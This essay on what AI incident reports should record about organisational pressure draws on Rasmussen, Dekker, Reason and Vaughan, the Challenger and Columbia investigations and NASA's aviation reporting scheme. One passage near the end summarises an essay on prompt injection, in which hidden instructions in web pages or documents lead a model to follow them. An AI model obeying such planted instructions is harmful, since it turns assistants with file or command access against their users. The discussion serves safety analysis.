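# What AI Incident Reports Should Record About Organisational Pressure, and Why They Miss Incidents

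## What an AI incident report is, and two ideas from safety science

An AI incident report is a written record of an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or came close to causing it. Pilots, hospital staff and nuclear plant operators have long filed such reports, but the practice is new for AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws. A reader may learn from a report what the system did but not why a company released it in that condition, and will not learn how many similar failures went unrecorded.

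### Who writes the reports, and who reads them

The developer (the organisation that builds and trains a model) or the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use, often inside its own product) may write the report. So may a user who suffered the harm, a journalist, whose account may be the only one the public gets, or a regulator after an inquiry. These writers know different things. For example, a developer has test results and perhaps logs, while a user has screenshots and a bill. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

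The public collections depend heavily on outsiders. The AI Incident Database, one of the most prominent, takes submissions from anyone, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gathers news stories from the web. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and that databases of this type often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat.

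An authority uses an incident report as an alert. It needs to know the system's name and version, the kind and scale of harm, whom to contact, and, most importantly, whether the system is still running. Speed matters more than depth. California's law gives a developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Nobody is likely to know the cause by then, so if the form requires one, people will guess.

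Engineers and investigators read a report to find causes, so they need to know the sequence of events, what recently changed in the system, which tests people ran or skipped, and who approved the release. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to preserve much of this. Their list of organisational context includes documented safeguards, oversight structures and the routes for approving or escalating decisions. It omits deadlines and staffing levels, though either can determine which safeguards people skip.

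Researchers, insurers and regulators count incidents to learn whether a type of failure is becoming more common, so they need dates, sectors and harm categories that mean the same thing in every record. Long narratives help investigators but are hard to turn into statistics. Even shared categories are difficult in practice. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but its editors have not applied any of them to the whole collection.

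One form can't serve all these readers without compromises. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both support learning and hold companies to account, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to volunteer what it knows.

### One failure, two reports

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim, however, count near misses as incidents, while the OECD's definition covers only harm that has happened. Statutes apply the duty to report to narrower categories, such as "serious incident" in the EU and "critical safety incident" in California. A *contributing factor* is a condition that made an incident more likely or worse without being its sole cause. One type is *organisational pressure*, which means commercial, schedule or workload demands that affect safety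 decisions.

In an invented case, a broadband company builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's language model and plans to launch it on 15 January. In October a rival releases its own chatbot, and the head of sales brings the launch forward to 20 November. The team drops the last two weeks of testing, which would have covered questions about contracts. One tester has already seen the chatbot give a wrong cancellation period and has opened a ticket, which her manager marks "after launch". In December the chatbot tells 340 customers that they can cancel for free within 60 days. The real limit is 14 days, and the company bills them.

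| Field | Report that stops at "model error" | Report that reaches the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The chatbot gave 340 customers a wrong cancellation period, and the company billed them. | The same. |
| Cause | The model produced a false statement. | The model produced a false statement, and no test before release covered contract questions. |
| Contributing factors | None. | Management moved the launch forward by eight weeks after a rival's release. The team cut two weeks of tests. A manager deferred a ticket about the same fault. |
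| Remedy | Engineers corrected the chatbot's instructions. | Engineers corrected the instructions. A named manager must now sign for any test that the team drops to meet a date. |

Only the "None" in the shorter report is false. But another company could learn from the report only that language models sometimes invent contract terms, which it presumably already knew. The psychologist James Reason had a similar complaint about investigations that end by blaming a careless nurse or pilot. Reason (2000) argued in *Human error* that looking for the individual origins of error isolates the unsafe act from the system around it. Attributing an incident to "model error" isolates the model's mistake in the same way.

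The longer report also risks blaming a deadline for a failure it did not necessarily cause, since plenty of rushed products work. The launch date is worth recording here because there is evidence linking it to the fault. The missing tests would have covered contract questions, and the ticket described the same error before launch. Without evidence like this, entries in a field for schedule pressure will mostly be judgments made in hindsight.

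### Drift into failure

In the invented case, one executive made a single, visible decision to hurry. Real organisations often have no such moment, and a model by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offers a reason. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically beyond the first boundary, the workload becomes unacceptable to the people doing it beyond the second, and performance is no longer safe beyond the third.

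Within those boundaries, people have some freedom in how they do a job, and they vary it from day to day. Rasmussen compared this variation to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas, but two pressures bias it. Management creates a "cost gradient" that pushes work away from economic failure, and staff discover an "effort gradient" that leads them away from overload. Both push work towards the safety boundary, so it is likely to migrate steadily in that direction. Safety campaigns counter this movement only while someone keeps running them.

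People may not notice how far they have moved, because hazardous systems usually have several defences and nothing happens when somebody breaches one. Each person's safety margin then depends on whether others, perhaps in another department, have breached the defences they control. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the accident includes equipment that a shipyard had added, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, and time pressure from operations managers. Each decision saved money or time locally, and none of the people involved could see the whole situation.

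Rasmussen argued that if someone had prevented the particular "root cause" of such an accident, another cause would very likely have triggered it at some other time. A report form with a single box for the root cause therefore encourages answers that are accurate but of little use. His model is qualitative, though, and his evidence for migration comes from court reports on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Disasters alone cannot show how many organisations under the same pressure avoided an accident, so the model is more useful for deciding what to look for in an investigation than for predicting what will happen next.

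Sidney Dekker, a researcher in human factors and safety, calls this movement drift into failure: a gradual approach to an accident through small decisions that each looked reasonable at the time. His 2011 book *Drift into Failure* gives it five features, which Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, lists again:

- **Scarcity and competition:** people must constantly trade safety against cost, and their many small trade-offs come to lean the same way.
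- **Small steps:** each departure goes only slightly beyond the last accepted norm, and the absence of an accident justifies the next.
- **Sensitive dependence on initial conditions:** a minor early choice can have large effects years later.
- **Unruly technology:** engineers can understand the parts in isolation and still not foresee how they will behave together in use.
- **Contribution of the protective structure:** boards, regulators and committees work under pressures of their own and can help to make a growing risk look acceptable.

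Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes how an airline maintenance interval grew in small steps. The part being maintained was the jackscrew, which moves the horizontal tail, on the Alaska Airlines aircraft that crashed off California in 2000. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. By 1996 it was eight months, or about 2,550 hours at that airline, more than eight times the original 300. The airline could measure the saving from each extension at once, but nobody could easily measure how much the extension reduced safety.

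Mechanics often did the greasing at night, outdoors, standing in the basket of a lift truck and reaching through a panel with room for one hand. They had no reason to report these conditions, which were a normal part of the job. Once people accept a departure from the standard as normal, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls "normalisation of deviance", they stop seeing it as an incident and will not report it, even if they have no fear of punishment. Dekker concludes that accidents in very safe systems follow from normal work and that incident reports can do little more to prevent them.

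He had Western commercial aviation in mind, and his conclusion applies less well to chatbots, which fail often and visibly. But it does bear on which fields a report should include. At Alaska Airlines the procedure itself had changed, so a field for departures from procedure would have been empty. There would have been plenty to record in a field for how the procedure had changed since the aircraft entered service.

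### Just culture, and who draws the line

The person who supplies the facts about the launch date may be describing a colleague's mistake or their own. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, argued that people keep quiet because reporting is extra work, because they doubt management will act and, above all, because they lack trust and fear reprisals. He proposed a just culture, in which people can report errors without punishment but still face sanctions for reckless or intentional harm. He rejected a blanket amnesty because staff would not find it credible if it covered sabotage.

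British Airways offers some evidence that the approach works. It told crews that it would consider discipline only for risks that no reasonably prudent employee would have taken. According to Reason, reports more than tripled from 1990, when the scheme began, to 1995, though they would probably have risen somewhat anyway as crews got used to it.

Reason's approach uses a substitution test to decide whether a person deserves blame. In Vietnam Airlines' wording, peers consider whether another person who was equally motivated, competent and qualified could have made the same error under similar circumstances. If so, the person who erred is likely to be blameless. If not, the peers look for failings in the system, such as insufficient training, before they consider negligence. The version in a guide from EPUT, a health trust in England, also covers whether senior colleagues failed to provide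 the usual supervision.

The test clears the manager who deferred the chatbot ticket, because plenty of competent managers would have done the same after losing eight weeks. A useful report should therefore examine the launch date. The test is harder to rely on for senior staff. Another head of sales, with a rival's product already out, would quite possibly have moved the launch too. In an industry where everyone hurries, comparison with peers can clear everyone, because peers share a practice that has drifted. An article in SHP, a British trade magazine, observes that models of culpability mostly target front-line workers, so safety managers may seldom apply the test to senior staff at all.

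Dekker argues that the line between protected and punishable acts exists only where people draw it, so what matters is who has the power to draw it. European aviation's definition of just culture, which the aviation safety site SKYbrary reproduces, excludes "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts" from protection. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Dekker replies that someone has to decide which acts fall into such categories. To call an act negligent, they must first settle what the normal standard was, how far below it the act fell, and what a prudent person would have done. He points to a 2003 European directive that barred states from prosecuting people who file aviation reports, except for gross negligence. The same states' prosecutors and judges would decide what counted as gross negligence.

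Dekker accepts that people can and do make these judgements, and his objection does not remove the practical need for Reason's distinction. It does support naming whoever makes the judgement. A company that writes its own incident report also decides whether its early release was a fair trade-off or a breach of its rules. A field naming the person who made that judgement would be easy to add.

### Two kinds of incompleteness

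Reason quotes Mike O'Leary of British Airways and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, who helped to run aviation reporting schemes, as saying that without trust a report will be selective, and that in the worst case there may be no report at all. The record can therefore lack facts that reporters left out, as well as whole incidents that nobody reported.

Incomplete reports and unreported incidents need different remedies. The broadband company's shorter report omits the launch date, which a better form and protection for the tester who opened the ticket might restore. Neither would help when a customer pays the wrong bill and never complains, because nobody fills in a form about her. The firm that trained the model may never hear of the error. The people who could report such incidents either do not see the harm or, like the mechanics, see nothing unusual, so fear has little to do with this gap.

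Measuring each gap also takes different evidence. An investigator can find omitted facts by comparing a report with emails, test records and later testimony. Estimating the number of unreported incidents requires a count from outside the reporting system. In aviation, for example, a study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US regulator's reporting systems. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents. That figure is useful evidence of the limits of automated monitoring, but it covers only detected incidents, so it doesn't measure how many were missed.

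## How the Challenger and Columbia investigations recorded schedule pressure

Two space shuttle accidents show how much investigators can recover from memos, test records and sworn testimony. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven crew members died in each accident. In both cases, investigators identified the part that failed and then asked why NASA, the US space agency, had kept flying with a fault it had known about for years.

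### O-ring damage that became acceptable

Each of *Challenger*'s booster rockets consisted of steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to hold in the hot gas. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected gas to reach the rings. The first reason for doubt came from a test in 1977, when the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos objecting to the design, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The commission found no reply to either memo.

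Shuttles began flying in 1981, and the first damage appeared on the second flight.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. | They did not raise it at the readiness review for the next flight. |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the backup ring might not seal once the joint opened. | Marshall reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup. In March 1983, about a week before the next launch, NASA waived its requirement for one. |
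| February 1984 | Primary rings in two joints had eroded. | They accepted more erosion. Thiokol put the possible maximum at 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test. |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the primary rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C). | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable", and flights continued. |
| June 1985 | A primary ring from an April flight had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. Its backup had eroded too. | Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. |

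The measurements let a reader check whether the erosion was "acceptable". In 1984 the worst erosion Thiokol predicted was only 0.005 inches less than the deepest cut at which it had shown a ring could still seal. A year later a ring eroded by almost twice the predicted maximum. Managers blamed a weak leak check on that joint and raised the test pressure for later flights, but higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As the pressure went up in stages, the share of flights with damage to the nozzle joints rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then to 88. Mulloy accepted under questioning that the leak check could cause the erosion.

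Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette" because each safe return seemed to justify a slightly lower standard for the next flight.

### The night before launch

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah spent the afternoon preparing charts and began presenting them by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida at 8.45 pm. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

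George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation, but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reading of the data. Thiokol then asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching.

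The witnesses largely agreed on this sequence but not on whether it amounted to pressure. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he had felt pressure from NASA's comments, while Mason said that those comments had made little difference to him. Hardy thought the discussion was no different from many earlier ones. According to other accounts, Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy said that he might have used some of those words, but that his point was about inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch.

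Lund's testimony is more useful than any of these impressions. He said that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its motors were ready to fly, but that evening it found itself trying to prove that they would fail, and it couldn't. He did not notice the reversal until several days later. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". That is a judgement about motive, and Mason's evidence suggests otherwise. But the record also shows who recommended what, who reversed it and at roughly what hour, and those facts can be established without inferring anyone's motive.

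### Twenty-four flights a year

NASA had promised Congress and its customers that the shuttle would make space travel routine and economical, which meant flying often. In 1985 it flew nine missions, scheduled 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission concluded, in a chapter called "Pressures on the System", that NASA would probably not have managed the 15 flights scheduled for 1986.

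The evidence of schedule pressure came from staffing, supply and training records. In some departments at Kennedy Space Center, overtime had reached almost 28 per cent, and many contract employees had worked 72 hours a week or longer. Fatigue had contributed to a serious incident with liquid oxygen on 6 January, less than five minutes before a planned launch. NASA had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed, so technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get *Challenger* ready. NASA's two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year.

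The pace also left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held *Challenger*'s main readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters and found more O-ring damage.

Everyone with a key role in the launch decision swore that no outsider had pressed for it. The commission also investigated a rumour that a live link with the crew was planned for the president's State of the Union address, and found no such plan. It concluded that outsiders had not intervened, but documented an overloaded programme. It wrote that the need to meet commitments "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns", but did not establish that the planned flight rate caused Thiokol's reversal on 27 January.

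### Rules followed, standards moved

Diane Vaughan, the sociologist behind the phrase "normalisation of deviance", studied the same evidence and came to a different view of the managers. She had expected to find misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says she picked the three most controversial rule violations for close study and found that the actions were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". Some commissioners had taken "waiving" a requirement to mean brushing it aside, but at NASA a waiver was a formal procedure. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argues that managers followed the rules after the standard of acceptable damage had moved, rather than knowingly breaking rules to keep to a schedule.

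She describes normalisation of deviance as a cycle. Engineers notice a departure from the design and treat it as a possible danger. They analyse it and conclude, with some evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The departure then becomes part of the normal range against which they judge the next one. An outsider who reads the whole history at once sees a steady decline, while the people involved saw a series of technical problems they had dealt with properly.

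Vaughan uses the term *culture of production* for the shared assumption that cost and schedule are a legitimate part of engineering work. People at NASA and its contractors expected to fly with imperfect designs and to support any objection with numbers. When NASA managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern on 27 January, he said he could not. He had photographs of soot and a judgement that cold was moving the joint "away from goodness", but this fell short of the proof his colleagues were used to. Because this kind of pressure can work without anyone giving an order, people may honestly answer "no" if an incident form includes the question "Was there pressure to release?"

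Vaughan uses *structural secrecy* to mean the way an organisation's departments, reporting lines and summaries keep information from people even when nobody means to hide it. After the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall, with temperature marked as a concern. The subject later reached headquarters as a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports about it went to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston. Late on 27 January 1986, Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about bad weather facing the ships that would recover the boosters. He left out the argument with Thiokol because he considered it settled at his own level. The Rogers Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference.

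Vaughan's claim that managers kept to the rules is open to some doubt. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and the commission found that Marshall had not done so. That looks like a broken rule, whether or not anyone meant to break it. Her explanation still fits the evidence better than deliberate recklessness does, since reckless managers would have had little reason to keep such careful records of the risks they were accepting.

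### Foam strikes and a fixed date

During *Columbia*'s last launch, a piece of insulating foam fell from the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle returned, hot gas entered the wing through the damage. NASA's original specification had barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, but debris caused so much damage on the first shuttle flight in 1981 that technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles.

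The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) details how NASA classified later foam strikes. In 1983 a large piece came off the bipod ramp, the foam around a fitting that joins the tank to the shuttle. NASA logged an "in-flight anomaly", which it had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the entry after technicians repaired the tiles, although the paperwork mentioned no correction to the foam. By 1990 NASA was calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. After a strike in 1992, one office classed the damage as an accepted risk and another decided there was no safety issue. In 1993 managers described foam debris as "in-family", or within previous experience.

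Another large piece of the ramp broke off in October 2002 and hit a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging an anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. Managers instead assigned an "action", which allowed flights to continue before anyone had found the cause. They first wanted an answer by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight in January. Programme rules did not require a readiness review to discuss an "action", so *Columbia*'s review documents contain nothing about the October loss.

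The reasons given for continuing to fly were weak. A slide at the 31 October review wrongly described the ramp's design as unchanged. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent probability that foam would not come off the same area again. At the board's direction, NASA re-examined its launch images and found two earlier losses that nobody had noticed, which put the rate at about 10 per cent of flights.

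NASA had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, and headquarters gave employees a screensaver that counted down to it. If the November 2002 flight had slipped past early December, NASA would have missed that date and a station crew would have stayed in orbit beyond its 180-day limit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the delivery date an "artificial requirement" that drove intense schedule pressure, and judged that it "appears to have influenced" the decision to downgrade the October foam loss. The date and the decision are documented, but the board inferred the link between them.

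The board also compared *Columbia*'s last flight with one in 1988, when debris badly damaged the shuttle *Atlantis*. Mission control had the crew inspect that damage with a camera on the robotic arm. In 2003 *Columbia* had no robotic arm on board, and managers declined to request images from elsewhere. By then most of them thought of foam as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Its investigation took nearly seven months and, according to its *Executive Summary*, involved more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews. A company filling in an AI incident form will not investigate on that scale, so it needs to have recorded the relevant facts already.

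### What a report has to contain

Schedule pressure was easiest to establish where somebody had written down a target, such as 24 flights a year or a launch on 19 February 2004. A report should give the target date and name the person or office that set it. Because many target dates are harmless, it should also state what would have happened if the date had slipped. At NASA, the limit on the station crew's stay and the Node 2 launch both made it harder to stop and investigate the foam.

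Readers also need to see each change in the acceptance standard, with the old limit, the new limit and the evidence for the change. A report that gave only the limits in force in January 1986 would have shown O-ring erosion as something NASA already allowed. Readers need to see changes in classification too. NASA labelled the foam loss of October 2002 an "action", and this new label removed the obligation to deal with it before the next flight.

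Waivers need separate entries, each with a name and a reason. The Rogers Commission found no mention of Mulloy's launch constraint or its six earlier waivers in any readiness briefing. Evidence to the commission showed that someone had written by hand on one copy of the problem report that the project manager could lift the constraint. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo requesting closure of the O-ring problem, although the company was still looking for a solution. Asked why, he told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called that entry an error.

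Finally, an incident report should follow an objection until someone fixes the problem or decides not to. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in a memo that a joint failure could kill people, and asked for a dedicated team. Thiokol announced one in August. By October the team's members were complaining that other departments were obstructing them, and one manager began his report with the word "HELP!" An incident report that stopped in August would have missed this and described a company responding well to criticism.

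An incident report should also record who heard an objection, and in what form. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at about 7 pm on 27 January that some people at Thiokol were worried about how the seals would perform in the cold. At about 5 am on launch day, his managers told him that the matter was resolved. He testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many engineers opposed it. In the invented chatbot case, the ticket marked "after launch" records an objection and its outcome, and the report should add whether the head of sales saw it.

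### Hindsight and dated records

An investigator who knows that an O-ring failed can pick out the O-ring memos from thousands of others. Critics of drift explanations such as Rasmussen's model and Dekker's five features say that people diagnose drift only after an accident. Almost any organisation might seem to have been drifting if someone searched its files with a disaster in mind.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the underlying problem, known as hindsight bias, in 1975. He gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, with four possible outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, then asked how likely each outcome had been, given the facts they had read. People rated an outcome as more likely if he had told them it happened, and they were largely unaware that this knowledge had affected them.

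Records made before the event reduce the problem, because the people who wrote them did not know the outcome. Boisjoly wrote his warning six months before the accident. The temperature data provide a stronger test. On 27 January managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage. Damage had happened in both cool and warm weather, so they saw no pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below. Those figures were available before the launch, and Thiokol's engineers had already raised temperature as a concern, so the commission had a reason to examine it that did not depend on knowing about the accident.

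Rasmussen's evidence came only from disasters, and dated records do less to correct that weakness. Michael Weeks, who signed the 1983 waiver, told the commission that he had considered the boosters among the least worrying parts of the programme. Finding out whether relaxed standards predict accidents would require the same information about flights, or software releases, that went well.

The loss of *Columbia* is the closest thing to an independent test of Vaughan's account. She had published her book seven years earlier, and the pattern she described recurred at NASA under different managers. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board invited her to speak at one of its hearings, so its members had some idea of what they might find. The recurrence supports her account of NASA more than it supports a general law about organisations.

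### The same idea applied to AI products

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies are coming to treat language models' output as dependable even though they know it is not. He focuses largely on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them. Companies warn customers about this but still sell assistants that can read private files or run commands. Rehberger thinks they risk mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security, much as NASA's managers took comfort from each safe landing.

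The comparison is plausible, but he was working from public material, where he could see the warnings and the products. To show that a standard had moved, he would have needed internal records of the limit a company first set for such an assistant, who relaxed it and whether anyone objected.

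## How the Aviation Safety Reporting System protects people who report

Outsiders can rarely get internal records of that kind unless somebody inside the organisation supplies them, and that person may risk losing a licence or a job. US aviation has worked on this problem for fifty years through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who sees something unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the scheme, and NASA runs it.

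### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

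In the spring of 1975, the FAA set up a reporting programme that offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported promptly and promised not to use their reports against them. But according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people in aviation still had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports, and the present scheme opened on 15 April 1976.

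NASA knew about aviation but had no power to fine an airline or suspend a pilot. NASA still cites public trust as the reason the FAA chose it to run the scheme. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA doesn't let the scheme's analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline, although some are active pilots. The FAA funds the scheme and has a seat on its advisory committee, so the scheme isn't wholly independent. However, the FAA receives a report with the pilot's name on it only if the report concerns a crime or an accident.

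### One report, from the form to the alert

An issue of *CALLBACK*, NASA's monthly newsletter, includes a first officer's account of a rushed approach. A jet's crew had prepared for one set of runways when controllers moved them to another, then changed the approach again at the last minute. The pilots hurried to enter the new route. The first officer described "task saturation" and a "snowball effect". The aircraft ended up in what NASA's editors called an undesirable state.

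Pilots file reports like this on a general form, and NASA has separate forms for controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators. Slides from NASA (2008) show a form with three parts: an identification strip, a section of general information and a narrative of the event. The general form, which NASA (2021) partly reproduces, has boxes for the weather, the light, the type of airspace and whether the crew took evasive action. The first officer can explain the late runway change in the narrative.

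The crew can report at any time, but anyone who wants protection from a penalty must report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff then date-stamp the report, and two analysts screen it within five working days. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for detailed analysis. NASA records a broad category for every report, but fewer than 20 per cent enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

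An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify anything vague in the narrative. The analyst can also ask about things a pilot may not have thought worth writing down, such as why the crew was rushing. NASA keeps the reporter's name until the analysis is finished so that analysts can make these calls. It then returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing, deletes anything that could identify the people involved and destroys the original.

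If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023 it sent one about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met standards, but said it would enlarge the painted "X" there and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert that year, an FAA office found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and arranged a correction. NASA could not have ordered either change, because the scheme has "no direct operational authority of its own", according to NASA's *Program Outputs*.

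By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although its table for February 2026 shows 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the February reports, and mechanics, whose working conditions mattered so much in the Alaska Airlines case, filed 260.

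### What the FAA promises, and to whom

One of a reporter's three protections is confidentiality. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (Advisory Circular 00-46F, 2021), the FAA will not ask NASA for a reporter's identity, and NASA will not give it. The FAA states that nobody has breached this confidentiality since NASA took over.

Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Title 14*, also prohibits the FAA from using a report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action. This protection does not cover information about accidents or criminal offences.

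The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from somewhere else, such as a controller who watched it happen. It can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. The circular's waiver applies at this point. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
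- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within the ten days.

The returned strip proves that the person filed a report. The waiver has less legal weight than the bar on using reports for enforcement, because it is agency policy in a document that expressly lacks the force of law. The FAA also decides whether a violation was inadvertent, so the enforcer keeps the power to draw the line between protected and punishable acts, which worried Dekker.

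NASA sends accident reports, with names included, to the FAA and to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. It sends reports of crimes, also with names, to the FAA and the Department of Justice. The full protection therefore covers near misses and less serious events, and a pilot who uses the form to report an accident gets neither anonymity nor a waiver.

### What pilots say about hurry

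McElhatton and Drew (1993) adapted *‘Hurry-up’ Syndrome Identified as a Causal Factor In Aviation Safety Incidents* from a study for NASA. They found 1,142 reports in the Aviation Safety Reporting System's database that used words such as "hurry", "rush" or "late", about 3 per cent of its full records. They analysed 125 of these from airline and commuter crews, each of which could mention several factors.

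| Factor in the report | Reports (of 125) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High workload of any kind | 100 | 80% |
| The pilot's own inclination to hurry | 80 | 64% |
| A delay | 69 | 55% |
| Pressure from gate or ground staff | 31 | 25% |
| Pressure from other crew or peers | 17 | 14% |
| Pressure from a supervisor | 1 | 1% |

Almost two-thirds of the errors began before the aircraft left the gate. Pilots at that stage may be handling fuel, weather, paperwork and a late repair at once, often with no fixed order for the tasks. Many of the errors were discovered only later, and a third of the incidents happened during take-off.

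Only one report mentioned pressure from a supervisor, but this is weak evidence that managers were blameless. The gate agents and dispatchers who rushed the crews were under pressure to keep flights on time, and McElhatton and Drew suggest that the publication of airlines' punctuality figures may have added to that pressure. A pilot deals with the gate agent but is not at the meeting where the turnaround time is set. Similarly, the tester in the chatbot case would know that she had lost two weeks of tests but might never hear about the rival's launch.

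Limits on duty hours exist largely to prevent fatigue, but they can give the crew of a delayed flight another reason to rush. McElhatton and Drew list crews' efforts to stay within their legal duty hours as one source of time pressure. They also describe the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A pilots' union that investigated the collision found that the KLM crew had worried about getting back to Amsterdam that evening within their permitted hours.

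NASA offers sets of 50 reports from the database, each on a particular topic, and the set on airline crew fatigue was the third most downloaded in 2023.

### Why the reports cannot give a rate

McElhatton and Drew selected reports that mentioned hurry, and pilots had submitted those reports voluntarily, so the percentages in that table are not estimates of how often pilots hurry or how often hurrying causes errors.

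In an older set of fatigue reports, NASA warned that voluntary reports are not a random sample of similar events. For example, it received several thousand reports a year of flights straying from their assigned altitude, which might have been more than half of all such cases or only a small fraction. The FAA likewise advises that people should not generally use the data to work out distributions or trends, though it considers the data very effective for finding hazards.

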